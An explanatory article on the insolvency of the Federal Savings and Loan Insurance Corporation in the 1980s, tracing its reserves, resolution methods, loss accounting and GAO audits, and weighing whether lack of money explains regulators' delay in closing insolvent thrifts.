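# The insolvency of the US thrift insurance fund, and why a body that cannot pay for a failure is slow to admit it

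## The thrift insurance fund and the cost of closing a failed thrift

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) was the US government corporation that insured deposits at savings and loan associations, specialist mortgage lenders also called thrifts. Congress created it in 1934 and abolished it in 1989. It had little to do until the 1980s, when hundreds of thrifts failed. The fund held too little money to close them, and its supervisors let many of them keep taking deposits and making loans for years. Accounts of the delay differ on whether the fund could not pay or people who could have supplied the money preferred not to.

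### Thrifts, their insurer and their supervisor

The first American thrift opened in Pennsylvania in 1831. Banks did not lend on houses at the time, so people who wanted homes pooled their savings, lent the money to a few members, and lent out the repayments as they came in. By 1980, according to Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis*, there were almost 4,000 thrifts with about $600 billion of assets. About $480 billion of that was mortgage loans, half of the country's home-mortgage debt.

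Under deposit insurance, the fund repays savers if their thrift cannot, up to a limit that Congress raised from $40,000 to $100,000 per account in 1980. This protects savings and removes the reason to withdraw them at the first bad rumour. But it also means insured savers have no reason to care whether their thrift is sound, so a thrift that owes more than it owns can still attract deposits. In 1982 Congress passed a resolution committing the full faith and credit of the United States to insured deposits, which reassured savers but added no money to the fund.

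The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, a body of three presidential appointees, ran FSLIC. It also chartered federal thrifts, wrote their rules and supervised them, and it had a history of promoting the industry's growth to make home loans easy to get. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured commercial banks, was an independent agency that did not charter them. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* notes this difference, and adds that the chief supervisor of thrifts in each region was the president of the regional Home Loan Bank, a lender owned by the local thrifts. The Bank Board's examiners were also poorly paid, earning an average of $24,775 in 1984 compared with $32,505 at the FDIC. So the Bank Board had often chartered the thrifts it had to declare failed, had an interest in the industry's reputation, and would have to find the money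 for each failure it declared.

### Where the fund's money came from

Each thrift paid the fund an annual premium of one-twelfth of 1% of its deposits, which was enough for about fifty years. In the mid-1980s the fund added a special assessment of one-eighth of 1%, bringing the total to about 21 cents on every $100 of deposits. Garcia (1988) pointed out in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One* that commercial banks were paying the FDIC 8.5 cents. The special assessment brought in money, but it also gave healthy thrifts a reason to leave for the FDIC, which limited how much the fund could raise this way.

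The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the fund's accounts for 1982. The fund earned $427 million from premiums that year and $604 million from interest on its investments. Much of its income came from investments, so every dollar it spent on closing a thrift also reduced its income in later years.

The fund had two reserves. The primary reserve, $5.69 billion at the end of 1982, was the fund's accumulated profit since 1934. The secondary reserve, $0.61 billion, consisted of premiums that thrifts had paid in advance under a law of the early 1960s, plus interest. GAO described the secondary reserve as available for losses, though the fund might also pay it back. Garcia was more sceptical, because the thrifts still counted it as an asset on their books. If the fund spent it, the industry's net worth would fall by the same amount, further weakening some weak thrifts.

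The two reserves totaled $6.3 billion, a little over 1% of the deposits they backed. The fund held about $200,000 in cash at the end of 1982 and kept the rest mostly in government and agency securities, some of which it could sell early only at a loss. It could also borrow $750 million from the Treasury and, from 1982, borrow from the Home Loan Banks. It borrowed from neither in 1981 or 1982, according to GAO's *The FSLIC Insurance Fund* (1983), a review of how the fund fared in those two years.

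### How higher interest rates made thrifts insolvent

A thrift took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent them out for decades at a fixed rate. This works as long as short-term rates stay below the rates on old mortgages. The rate on six-month Treasury bills rose from 7.6% in 1978 to an average of 13.8% in 1981. Savers moved from low-rate passbook accounts to certificates that paid close to the market rate, while the old mortgages kept earning their original rates. In 1982 the average thrift paid 11.38% for its money and earned about 10.80% on its loans and investments, and around four thrifts in five lost money.

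The mortgages lost more value than the yearly losses suggest. The FDIC gives the example of a $100,000 loan paying 8%. When new loans pay far more, a buyer might give only $80,000 for it, but the thrift still owes its depositors the full $100,000. A thrift with a thousand such loans has $100 million of deposits and assets worth $80 million, and it will serve as the example from here on.

An insolvent thrift could stay open for a long time. A thrift records the interest it owes savers as an expense, but most savers leave the interest in their accounts, so the thrift pays out little cash. Borrowers meanwhile keep making their monthly payments. In 1981 the industry lost about $5 billion but still had, by GAO's calculation, a positive net cash flow of about $73 billion. A firm in most other trades would have run out of cash, but an insolvent thrift generally kept operating until the authorities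 stopped it.

### Four ways to end a failed thrift

If the Bank Board does decide to stop it, the most direct method is a payout, in which the fund repays every depositor, takes the thrift's assets and sells them over the following months or years. For the example thrift, assuming every deposit is under the insurance limit, the fund needs $100 million at once. It later recovers $80 million from the sales, so its final loss is $20 million.

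In a deposit transfer, another institution takes over the deposits and as many of the assets as it wants, and the fund pays the difference. An acquirer that takes all the assets needs $20 million from the fund. If it takes only the better half, worth say $50 million, the fund must pay $50 million and keeps $30 million of assets to sell. Garcia notes that the fund typically kept the worst assets.

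A merger with FSLIC aid joined the failed thrift to a stronger one. The fund could pay a lump sum or promise to cover the shortfall in instalments, which required very little cash at the time of the merger. The Bank Board could also force a failing thrift to merge, and it often found a partner willing to take the thrift without aid.

| Method, for a thrift with $100 million of deposits and assets worth $80 million | Cash the fund needs on the day | Shortfall, and who bears it |
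|---|---|---|
| Payout to depositors | $100 million | $20 million, the fund |
| Deposit transfer, acquirer takes assets worth $50 million | $50 million | $20 million, the fund |
| Deposit transfer, acquirer takes all the assets | $20 million | $20 million, the fund |
| Merger with aid, ten yearly payments of $2 million plus interest | $2 million | $20 million, the fund |
| Merger without aid | Nothing | $20 million, the acquirer |

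The shortfall is $20 million in every row, but the cash the fund needs on the day of the resolution ranges from zero to $100 million. In the last row the fund has no resolution loss because the acquirer has taken on the shortfall. The acquirer may want the branches and customers, or it may expect interest rates to fall and the mortgages to recover. Accounting rules also helped, because they let the acquirer record the $20 million shortfall on its books as an asset called goodwill.

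The table simplifies real cases. Acquirers sometimes paid a premium to enter a new market, which reduced the fund's loss, and forced sales of bad assets increased it. Wolf (1987), in *The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation*, testimony to Congress for GAO, put the cost of liquidation in 1982 at 37 cents per dollar of acquired assets. Even so, the fund's actions in 1981 clearly show the gap between cash need and final loss.

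In the first half of 1981 the fund dealt with nine thrifts, largely by the older methods. They had $1.6 billion of assets, and the fund spent about $930 million in cash on them, or 58% of that amount. Of this, $560 million was spent on assets that the fund would later sell, and GAO expected the final cost to be about $350 million. GAO estimated that at that rate of spending the fund could have handled thrifts with at most $12 billion to $15 billion of assets before it needed new money. From the middle of 1981 the fund switched to mergers with aid spread over as long as twelve years. By the end of 1982 it had used these mergers for 98 thrifts with $40.6 billion of assets, at an initial cash cost of about $300 million, less than 1% of the assets.

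GAO also thought the new method was cheaper in the end, at about $1.8 billion in present value, or 4% to 5% of assets, against roughly 22% for the nine earlier cases. Some of that saving was real, since buyers from other states paid more than local ones. Much of it, though, was a bet on interest rates. The fund was covering losses as they appeared on the thrifts' books and relying on the mortgages to regain their market value over time. GAO warned in its notes to the figures that the fund's liabilities could grow if rates rose well above their level when the fund signed the agreements. Rates fell sharply after August 1982, so the bet looked good when GAO was writing.

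From 1934 until about 1979, the fund aided 124 thrifts and had to close and pay off only 13. Of the 835 thrifts that disappeared between January 1980 and December 1982, GAO counted only two that ended in liquidation and payout. Another 118 merged with aid, 271 merged without aid in deals the Bank Board arranged, and the remaining 444 merged voluntarily.

### How many thrifts had failed by the end of 1982

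The answer depends on how one measures net worth, the amount by which a thrift's assets exceed its debts. Three measures were in use.

Generally accepted net worth follows ordinary American business accounting. It carries a mortgage at its original cost, less repayments, and counts goodwill as an asset. Regulatory net worth, the Bank Board's own version, was looser. It let a thrift add items such as the appraised rise in the value of its offices, and spread a loss on the sale of old loans over ten years. Tangible net worth leaves out goodwill and other intangible assets, and is the strictest of the three.

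Even the tangible measure does not mark mortgages down to what a buyer would pay. The example thrift, with $100 million of old mortgages at cost and $100 million of deposits, has a net worth of zero on all three measures, although it is $20 million short at market prices. The shortfall reduces tangible net worth only when a healthy thrift acquires this thrift. The acquirer records the mortgages at $80 million and adds $20 million of goodwill, so its generally accepted and regulatory net worth do not change, but its tangible net worth, which excludes goodwill, falls by $20 million. The industry reported net worth of about $25 billion at the end of 1982. Its tangible net worth was about $4 billion, or 0.5% of assets, and GAO observed that at market values its net worth would have been negative.

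Garcia counts 222 insolvent thrifts at that date under generally accepted accounting principles, with $63.5 billion of assets. The FDIC, using the tangible measure, counts 415, with $220 billion of assets, nearly a third of the industry. The fund had $6.3 billion, and a national commission that reported in 1993 estimated that closing the larger group in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion.

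The $25 billion estimate assumes that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10%, a figure the FDIC gives in a footnote. The actual shortfall was unknown because nobody had sold the assets. But even a 5% shortfall would have cost around $11 billion, and the fund could have covered all 415 thrifts only if the shortfall had been below about 3%. Whether the fund was large enough depends more on the choice of measure. With the same 10% shortfall, closing Garcia's 222 thrifts would have cost $6.4 billion, almost exactly what the fund held. A Bank Board official who trusted the generally accepted figures could therefore have believed that the fund was just about big enough.

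Officials at the time were more optimistic. The fund's managers said in the notes to the 1982 accounts that its resources, including the right to raise premiums, would cover any losses in the foreseeable future. FSLIC estimated that as many as 100 thrifts, with about $15 billion of assets, might become insolvent by the end of 1984 even if interest rates stayed moderate, and GAO put the cost of merging them at about $300 million. GAO's figure assumed that mergers would be as cheap as they were in 1982, and it excluded thrifts that could survive with help from the fund.

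The $25 billion is also an estimate of the fund's eventual loss, not of the cash it would have needed up front. Robinson describes it as the cost of paying off the insured depositors, but repaying the depositors of thrifts with $220 billion of assets would have taken something like $220 billion at once, most of which the fund would have recovered later. Even at 58% of assets, the share the fund laid out on its nine cases in early 1981, it would have needed about $128 billion in cash.

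## How the fund became insolvent and how its accounts showed it

In early 1983 the fund held about a quarter of what it would have cost to close the insolvent thrifts. Its year-end accounts still showed it as solvent through 1985. The table lists FDIC figures for the fund's reserves and for the number of open thrifts with negative tangible net worth.

| End of year | FSLIC reserves ($ billion) | Thrifts with negative tangible net worth | Assets of those thrifts ($ billion) |
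|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 6.5 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 1981 | 6.2 | 112 | 28.5 |
| 1982 | 6.3 | 415 | 220.0 |
| 1983 | 6.4 | 515 | 284.6 |
| 1984 | 5.6 | 695 | 360.2 |
| 1985 | 4.6 | 705 | 358.3 |
| 1986 | −6.3 | 672 | 343.1 |
| 1987 | −13.7 | 672 | 353.8 |
| 1988 | −75.0 | 508 | 297.3 |

The fund's reserves hardly tracked the number of insolvent thrifts. From 1980 to 1983 that number grew twelvefold, while the reserves fell by only $0.1 billion. During 1986 the number fell slightly, but the reserves fell by almost $11 billion, mostly because the fund admitted it would owe more for thrifts it had not yet dealt with.

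### What moved the reserves

Until 1983 the fund's income roughly kept pace with the losses it recorded. Its run of annual losses began in 1984, when it lost $879 million. That year it recorded costs of $1.29 billion for mergers it had agreed to support and almost $0.6 billion for thrifts it had closed. GAO qualified its opinion on the 1984 accounts because it could not confirm the value of $1.3 billion of assets that three large failures had left with the fund.

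In 1985 the new special assessment brought in about $1 billion, but the fund still lost $1.1 billion. Closed thrifts cost it about $1.3 billion. It wrote off another $653 million on certificates it had bought from weak thrifts to prop up their capital. It also recorded, for the first time, a liability of $1.56 billion for troubled thrifts it had not yet helped. Without that liability it would have reported a profit of about $450 million. A credit of $311 million reduced the loss. It came from lower forecasts of interest rates and from a change in method, in which the fund began to count its future payments under merger agreements at their present value.

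The fund lost $10.9 billion in 1986 and $8.6 billion in 1987. It partly offset the 1987 loss with $1.2 billion of new capital from the recapitalisation Congress passed that August. In 1988 the deficit grew by another $61 billion. Most of the 1986 and 1987 losses came from the liability for thrifts the fund had not yet dealt with, so the rule for recording that liability strongly affected the losses it reported.

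### When a failed thrift became a loss to the fund

The fund took on an obligation to a thrift's savers as soon as it insured the thrift, but it recorded the cost much later. GAO's *Financial Audit* (1986) explains that before 1985 the fund recorded a loss only when the Bank Board approved aid for a particular thrift. FSLIC considered it impracticable to estimate what it would owe for the other thrifts.

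The example thrift has $100 million of insured deposits, and its assets have fallen to $80 million. The fund records no loss when this happens. While the thrift stays open, it keeps paying premiums of about $208,000 a year, including the special assessment, and the fund counts them as income. The accounts therefore show the fund getting slightly richer as long as the insolvent thrift stays open.

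Suppose the Bank Board now approves a payout. The fund records the expected $20 million shortfall as a loss, and its reserves fall by that amount. Even if the thrift had been insolvent for five years, the whole loss appears in the accounts for the year of the approval.

From 1985, if FSLIC judged that a thrift would probably need aid and could make a reasonable estimate of the cost, it added that cost to an allowance for unresolved cases. For the example thrift, the reserves fall by $20 million at that point, before any cash moves. The later payout reduces them further only if the estimate was too low.

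This is close to the ordinary accounting test for uncertain losses, and it was easier to defend when high interest rates were the main problem. A thrift with sound mortgages might recover if rates fell, so its failure was not yet a probable cost. Wolf accepted in his 1987 testimony that delay had not been unreasonable in those years. But by 1987 most of the cases waiting for the fund involved bad loans and investments, which lower rates would not fix.

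The test also left much to FSLIC's own judgement. The allowance mainly covered the caseload, the failed thrifts for which FSLIC had formally accepted responsibility. A thrift outside the caseload could be deeply insolvent without affecting the fund's reported position. The economist Edward Kane has argued that officials gained when losses stayed off the books.

Lax accounting for the thrifts themselves helped keep the caseload small. The FDIC notes that the Bank Board had to wait until a thrift was insolvent under the Board's own regulatory accounting rules before it acted. At the end of 1984, only 71 thrifts were insolvent under those rules, although 695 had negative tangible net worth. Two years later, 672 had negative tangible net worth, about 460 were insolvent under generally accepted accounting principles, and 225 were insolvent under the regulatory rules, while the caseload contained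 183.

### The 1985 accounts

The first allowance, $1.56 billion at the end of 1985, was small compared with what FSLIC expected to pay. GAO's report on those accounts gives FSLIC's estimate that more than 200 thrifts would need help over the following years, at a cost of $16 billion to $22 billion. The fund kept nearly all of this off its balance sheet and reported reserves of $4.6 billion. If it had recorded the full estimate, and if that estimate included the $1.56 billion, the fund would have shown a deficit of roughly $10 billion to $16 billion, one year before GAO found a deficit.

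That calculation is a little unfair to FSLIC, because some of the 200 thrifts had probably not failed yet, and an insurer does not normally record losses on future failures. GAO agreed with the new method and explained that the allowance covered only near-term losses, while the reserves existed to meet later ones. But the reserves were less than a third of even the low estimate.

In the notes to the accounts, FSLIC's managers said they believed the fund had enough money to help troubled and failed thrifts, given its borrowing authority and a recapitalisation. Congress was still considering the recapitalisation and did not pass one until the following year.

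### The 1986 audit

The Bank Board reported that the fund had $1.9 billion of reserves at the end of 1986. In February 1987, GAO officials confirmed that they had found the fund insolvent. The Los Angeles Times, in *An audit found FSLIC ended 1986 with a deficit* (1987), attributed the disagreement largely to the accounting for 60 ailing thrifts that the fund was supporting.

GAO's estimate of the deficit then grew. On 3 March Wolf told a House subcommittee that the fund needed to record a liability of around $8 billion for cases requiring action soon, which would put it more than $3 billion in deficit. *Financial Audit* (1987), the completed audit that GAO released on 27 May, raised the liability to $10.5 billion and the deficit to $6.3 billion. GAO also qualified its opinion, making it subject to the fund finding enough money to keep operating and meet its obligations.

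GAO's *Financial Audit* (1988) prints the 1986 accounts beside those for the next year, and the deficit can be rebuilt from them.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Primary reserve at the start of 1986 | 3.783 |
| Net loss for the year | −10.940 |
| Secondary reserve, moved into the primary reserve | 0.824 |
| Primary reserve at the end of 1986 | −6.333 |

The fund earned $2.4 billion during the year and recorded $13.3 billion of expenses. The largest expense, $8.9 billion, came from raising the allowance for unresolved cases from $1.56 billion to $10.5 billion. Another $3.2 billion was the expected shortfall on the fund's claims against thrifts it had closed, and $0.9 billion was for merger agreements.

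If the allowance had not changed, the fund would have ended 1986 with reserves of about $2.6 billion. The Bank Board's figure of $1.9 billion is not far from that, and implies an allowance of about $2.3 billion if the Bank Board and GAO agreed on everything else. So the fund's solvency depended almost entirely on the estimated cost of the unresolved thrifts.

GAO had much the stronger case on that point. The 183 thrifts in the caseload reported a combined tangible net worth of minus $8.2 billion, and an allowance of $2.3 billion would have covered little more than a quarter of that shortfall. The fund also usually lost more on a failed thrift than the thrift's reported shortfall. Even GAO's figure of $10.5 billion proved too low, and the fund had to add $6.9 billion to it within a year.

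The fund was short of money even before counting the allowance. According to Wolf, it had about $4.0 billion of cash and other liquid assets at the end of 1986, against $5.0 billion of notes and accounts payable to insured thrifts.

The Bank Board was reporting positive reserves, but its chairman had recently said publicly that the fund would need $23.5 billion for known and borderline cases, about twelve times the reported reserves, and he was asking Congress for new money. The Bank Board was therefore not concealing the size of the problem, although its accounts would have badly misled anyone who read them without also listening to the chairman.

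### What the finding did to the insured thrifts

Unlike the chairman's estimate, the audited deficit had a consequence for the thrifts' own accounts. The thrifts still listed their prepaid premiums in the secondary reserve as assets because they expected to get the money back when the fund recovered. Once the fund's losses exceeded all its reserves, nothing was left to back those claims.

The fund moved the $824 million from the secondary reserve into the primary one. This reduced the reported deficit from about $7.2 billion to $6.3 billion but brought in no cash, because the fund already held the money. Declaring insolvency also weakened the thrifts the fund insured, as Garcia had described, because they had to remove the secondary reserve from their assets, and their combined net worth fell by roughly $824 million.

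The thrifts were furious about the write-off. The Los Angeles Times reported in *S&Ls Accuse U.S. of 'Confiscating' Reserve Funds* that their trade association, the US League of Savings Institutions, was considering suing. Its president suggested that the Bank Board was trying to rush Congress into approving a larger recapitalisation than the industry wanted. The Bank Board's chief of staff called the charge of confiscation a lie and said GAO's auditors had forced the write-off. Unlike the Bank Board, GAO would not have to pay for closures or repair relations with the industry afterwards.

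The $824 million write-off was modest, at about 6% of the industry's tangible capital at the end of 1986 and less than 0.1% of its assets. Great Western Financial, a large Californian thrift company, expected to lose about $30 million of its $1.7 billion of capital, which its chairman conceded was not a great amount. But Wolf counted 598 thrifts with net worth between zero and 3% of assets in September 1986, and for those closest to zero even a small write-off could matter. The losses could not have set off a wave of failures, but they gave the industry a reason to resist the finding.

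Congress soon gave the thrifts most of their claim back. The recapitalisation law of August 1987 let them deduct their old shares of the secondary reserve from future special assessments. These shares totalled $818.7 million at the end of 1987, and thrifts could use 20% of the remaining balance each year from 1988. The notes to the accounts in GAO's report describe this arrangement. The fund's deficit had shrunk by $824 million in 1986, and the fund would now pay for that reduction by collecting less in premiums.

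### The 1987 audit

The deficit more than doubled in 1987, and an early figure was again too low. In April 1988 the Wall Street Journal put the deficit at $11.6 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How to Take Savings and Loans Off the Sick List* (1988). GAO's audited figure in May was $13.7 billion.

The allowance for unresolved cases had reached $17.4 billion. It covered the 205 thrifts then in the caseload and a few in the Southwest that FSLIC expected to deal with in 1988. The number of thrifts in the caseload had not grown much since 1986, and their total assets had fallen from $55.1 billion to $52.1 billion. But their reported tangible net worth had fallen from minus $8.2 billion to minus $14.6 billion, as thrifts that the fund had not closed kept losing money.

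The allowance did not cover almost 300 other thrifts, with assets of about $88 billion, that were insolvent under generally accepted accounting principles. FSLIC expected them to cost at least $5.3 billion, the amount by which their debts exceeded their tangible assets. GAO expected $9 billion to $19 billion because the thrifts were losing money, FSLIC would probably not reach them for several years, and past cases had cost much more than reported net worth implied.

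The two ratios GAO cites come close to reproducing its range, though GAO does not show its arithmetic. Over the previous three years, resolutions had generally cost almost 70% more than a thrift's negative tangible net worth, and adding 70% to $5.3 billion gives $9 billion. They had also cost more than 20% of a thrift's assets, and 21% to 22% of $88 billion is about $19 billion.

The 70% margin also suggests that the allowance may have been too low. Adding 70% to the caseload's $14.6 billion shortfall gives about $25 billion, well above the $17.4 billion the fund recorded. The fund had some better information, since its allowance included prices bidders had offered for particular thrifts. But it also assumed it could sell or merge nearly all of the thrifts, although almost a third of its resolutions in the previous five years had been liquidations, which nearly always cost more.

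The allowance did capture the worst cases, since the caseload held about two-fifths of the insolvent thrifts but nearly three-quarters of the reported shortfall. The larger problem was that the fund's deficit included nothing for thrifts outside the caseload. Adding GAO's estimated range for them would have raised the deficit from $13.7 billion to between $23 billion and $33 billion.

In the note explaining the allowance, FSLIC's managers acknowledged that the industry's problems might cost $22.7 billion (the allowance plus the $5.3 billion for the other thrifts) or more. But two sentences later they said they believed that "adequate resources exist to provide needed assistance to troubled or failed thrifts."

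They could reach that conclusion by counting future income. FSLIC expected to receive about $28 billion of net new money over the next ten years from premiums, special assessments, bonds issued under the 1987 law and sales of assets from closed thrifts. That was more than the $22.7 billion, but it might not cover the $26 billion to $36 billion that GAO estimated for the caseload and the 300 other thrifts together.

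The $28 billion was itself doubtful. It depended on insured deposits growing by more than 7% a year, faster than in the previous three years, and on few thrifts leaving the fund when a ban on departures expired in August 1988. It also assumed that the special assessment would stay in place for the full ten years, although the 1987 law provided for phasing it out. On the spending side, FSLIC assumed that interest rates would not rise much and that virtually no new cases would appear for a decade. It also assumed it would deal with most of the problem thrifts within two years, while the income to pay for them would arrive over ten.

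GAO called these assumptions relatively optimistic, which seems to understate the problem. It concluded that Congress might well have to act again. Subject to that warning, it still accepted that the accounts were fairly presented under the accounting rules. Its opinion letter mentioned the 300 thrifts, but the deficit did not include their cost.

### What the 1988 figure added

The fund's accounts for 1988 showed a deficit of $75 billion. Only part of the change came from the large losses thrifts made that year. The fund also recognised losses that had been building up for years in thrifts it had left open.

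Much of the increase came from thrifts the fund dealt with during 1988. The FDIC counts 190 failures that year, with $98 billion of assets and an estimated cost of $46.7 billion. That is more than the combined cost of the failures it lists for 1980 to 1987. Many of these thrifts had been in the 1987 caseload, so the fund had already recorded part of their cost. Even if it had used the entire $17.4 billion allowance on them, about $29 billion of the cost would have been new.

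The terms of the deals added to the cost. GAO's *Thrift Resolutions* (1990) examined 96 agreements from 1988 and 1989, covering 199 insolvent thrifts. The fund generally promised to make up each thrift's negative net worth, cover later losses on certain assets, and guarantee the buyer a return on those assets until they were sold. The larger agreements typically ran for five or ten years, but the fund had to record a loss for its promises once the Bank Board approved a deal. FSLIC first estimated the payments at $61.9 billion, and the FDIC later raised the estimate to $67 billion. Those totals are larger than the FDIC's $46.7 billion partly because they include the 1989 deals and years of interest.

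The deficit grew by $61 billion, and the new cost of the 1988 failures, about $29 billion, accounts for less than half of that. Most of the rest probably came from insolvent thrifts that were still open, of which GAO counted about 350 at the end of 1988. In its review of the agreements, GAO attributed the fund's final deficit both to the cost of its resolutions and to its liability for insolvent thrifts that were still operating. The 1988 deficit therefore probably included a much larger share of the cost of thrifts still waiting for action than the 1987 deficit had.

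GAO released its audit of the fund's 1988 accounts, *Financial Audit* (1989), on 31 October 1989. Congress had already abolished the fund on 9 August, when the fund's deficit stood at $87 billion, and had authorised the Treasury to cover what the fund's successor could not pay.

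## The view that the fund could not afford to act

The most sympathetic explanation of the delay is that the Bank Board had no money to do anything else. GAO came to this view in the spring of 1987, Garcia repeated it in 1988, and the FDIC's later history applies it as far back as the start of the decade. The evidence is strong for 1987 but weaker the further back one goes.

### The fund in early 1987

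GAO's *Thrift Industry*, a briefing report of 6 May 1987 for the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, concluded that forbearance "may no longer be a matter of choice but a necessity." About two weeks earlier, the Bank Board's chairman had testified that the fund's cash and short-term securities had fallen below $1 billion. The fund insured about $900 billion of deposits, so these assets came to at most 11 cents for every $100 insured. In September 1986, 445 thrifts, with average assets of about $250 million, were insolvent under generally accepted accounting principles. If their deposits roughly matched their assets, $1 billion would have repaid the depositors at four thrifts of average size.

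The fund could not cover the eventual losses either. GAO calculated that the Bank Board's $23.5 billion estimate for known cases was equivalent to losing 20.8% of the assets of all 445 thrifts.

Waiting for premiums to build up would not have helped much. A separate GAO report on the recapitalisation plan, also titled *Thrift Industry* (March 1987), gives the chairman's figures for 347 thrifts under special supervision. They were losing $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year. The chairman said this was more than the fund's income for 1986, though the audited accounts later put that income at $2.4 billion, slightly more than the losses. The fund would not have had to bear all of those losses, but it was clearly not going to become solvent by saving its income.

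In the March report, GAO wrote that the state of the fund's reserves "virtually precludes its taking any action at the present time." This was slightly exaggerated, because the fund had acted during 1986. It began the year with 93 serious cases and, according to Wolf, acted on 49 of them. It closed 17, found merger partners or buyers for 23, and put nine under new managers. Its list of serious cases still doubled. Its earning assets fell from $6.1 billion to $3.8 billion over the year. By the end of the year, it held about $12 billion of claims on the assets of failed thrifts and expected to collect only about $5 billion of that.

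Some of the forbearance in 1987 was still a choice. In February the Bank Board announced that it would tolerate low capital at well-managed thrifts in depressed regions, normally if their regulatory net worth was at least 0.5% of assets. But 250 thrifts had been below 0.5% the previous September, 237 of them insolvent under generally accepted accounting principles, and they were still operating. GAO's finding that forbearance was necessary applies much better to these thrifts than to the ones the February policy was meant for.

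The thrift industry and lawmakers from states with troubled thrifts also wanted forbearance, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on GAO's finding, *Outlook Grim for Recovery of 445 Ailing S&Ls*. Political pressure and lack of money both favored keeping thrifts open, so either could explain why they stayed open. Garcia thought the Bank Board gave way reluctantly, because it had no money.

Garcia's article does not independently support GAO, though, because Garcia directed GAO's economic analysis group, was the contact for the May report, and reused its tables. GAO took the cash figure and the $23.5 billion estimate from the Bank Board, which was asking Congress for money at the time. The best independent evidence is GAO's own audit, which had found the fund insolvent. Even if the Bank Board had doubled its true estimate to impress Congress, the true estimate of about $12 billion would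 still have been far more than the fund had.

### What the fall in resolutions shows

GAO and Garcia also point to how few thrifts the Bank Board dealt with as insolvencies rose. The table gives GAO's counts, which use generally accepted accounting principles to define insolvency.

| Year | Mergers without aid | Mergers with aid | Liquidations | Total resolutions | Insolvent thrifts at year end |
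|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 21 | 11 | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| 1981 | 56 | 23 | 1 | 80 | 53 |
| 1982 | 166 | 46 | 1 | 213 | 222 |
| 1983 | 31 | 33 | 6 | 70 | 281 |
| 1984 | 13 | 17 | 9 | 39 | 434 |
| 1985 | 11 | 22 | 10 | 43 | 449 |
| 1986 | 4 | 22 | 21 | 47 | 445 (September) |

Resolutions fell from 213 in 1982 to fewer than 50 a year from 1984 to 1986, while the number of insolvent thrifts doubled. This drop is weak evidence that the fund was running out of money, because most of it was in mergers without aid, which cost the fund nothing. There were 166 fewer resolutions in 1986 than in 1982, and the decline in these mergers accounts for 162 of them. Resolutions that did cost the fund money fell from 47 in 1982 to 26 in 1984, then rose to 43 in 1986.

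The recovery was smaller than it looks, because 12 of the 21 liquidations in 1986 created new thrifts under managers the Bank Board had chosen. The early figures are also uncertain, since GAO counted 118 assisted mergers from 1980 to 1982 in its 1983 audit report and this table has only 80. Still, the fund paid for roughly as many resolutions in 1985 and 1986 as in the early 1980s, and its spending on each was rising.

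A shortage of money could still explain part of the fall in free mergers. Garcia gives several reasons why buyers disappeared. One is unrelated to the fund's finances. Banks and thrifts could now cross state lines more easily, so they no longer needed to buy a failed thrift to enter a new state. But the fund's finances also mattered, because it could no longer afford to take over a failed thrift's bad loans, and few buyers wanted a thrift that came with them. Two other economists, Catherine England and Thomas Huertas, pointed out that the fund's insolvency also made its promises to cover a buyer's losses less valuable.

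The thrifts had also changed. In 1982 a buyer might have taken over the example thrift without aid and waited for its mortgages to recover. By 1986 a thrift with the same $20 million shortfall was more likely to have lent the money to a failed property developer, and a buyer would want the $20 million in cash, or a promise of payment it could trust. So the Bank Board needed more money for each merger just as the fund was running out of it.

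GAO noted in its March 1987 report that even with enough money for every case, the fund would not have had the staff to handle them all at once.

### When the shortage began

GAO and the FDIC disagree about the early 1980s. In May 1987 GAO called the 1982 forbearance "an explicit choice on the part of both regulators and Congress." It considered the choice reasonable, though the results were mixed. Of the 222 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982, 65 had positive net worth by September 1986, 80 were still insolvent and 77 no longer existed.

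The FDIC history, by contrast, identifies the fund's lack of real resources as the primary problem from the start. It also reports that many officials believed the insolvencies existed only on paper. Both can be true, but the second weakens the first as an explanation of the delay, because an official who thinks a thrift is insolvent only on paper will leave it open however much money the fund has.

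The FDIC says that the fund's $5.6 billion at the end of 1984 was not enough to close the 71 thrifts that were insolvent even under the Bank Board's lenient rules. Those thrifts had $14.8 billion of assets, but the FDIC does not estimate what closing them would have cost. GAO's 1986 briefing report *Thrift Industry Problems* gives the average loss on failed thrifts in 1984 as 14.7% of their assets. At that rate, closing the 71 would have cost about $2.2 billion, well under half of the fund's reserves.

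The loss would have had to reach about 38% of assets to exhaust the fund. That was possible, because these were among the weakest thrifts in the country, and liquidations had cost 37 cents per dollar of assets in 1982 and would cost 50 cents by 1986. The FDIC's later estimates imply an average loss of 33% on the thrifts that failed in 1985. At that rate the 71 thrifts would have cost $4.9 billion, nearly the whole fund. But nobody could have known the 1985 rate at the end of 1984, and the rate was probably higher in part because the thrifts that failed in 1985 had stayed open longer.

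Having enough cash to act was a harder test for the fund. GAO's audit shows that the fund's investments at the end of 1984 would have sold for $5.5 billion, and that about $2.9 billion of them were overnight funds or securities due within a year. Repaying the depositors of the 71 thrifts would have taken roughly $14.8 billion. If the fund had laid out 58% of the thrifts' assets, as it did in its nine cases in early 1981, it would have needed $8.6 billion, more than it could raise even with its $750 million credit line from the Treasury. If buyers had taken over all the assets, it would have needed only about $2.2 billion, which it could have paid without selling any long-term securities.

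So the FDIC's claim is right if closing a thrift means paying out its depositors, and probably wrong if a sale or merger also counts. Finding 71 buyers would have been difficult, since the fund arranged only 17 mergers with aid in 1984, but the obstacle would have been a shortage of buyers as much as a shortage of money.

The fund could not have dealt with every insolvent thrift at the end of 1984. The 434 thrifts that were insolvent under generally accepted accounting principles had $101.6 billion of assets and would have cost about $15 billion at the 14.7% loss rate. The 255 that were also losing money would have cost about $8.2 billion. The fund had $5.6 billion, enough to cover the losses on thrifts with about $38 billion of assets. By the FDIC's count, the thrifts that failed in 1984 had only $5.6 billion of assets and cost about $0.9 billion. The fund could have afforded to do considerably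 more that year than it did, even while keeping some money in reserve.

The Bank Board denied being out of money as late as January 1986. In a letter that GAO printed with its briefing report, the Bank Board complained that GAO had overstated the fund's difficulties. It expected about $1.9 billion in premiums that year and $2.1 billion the next, plus almost $0.5 billion a year from investments. It also thought it could borrow up to $5 billion from the Home Loan Banks over about five years, and it had never used the Treasury credit line. It planned to put off cash payments while this income accumulated.

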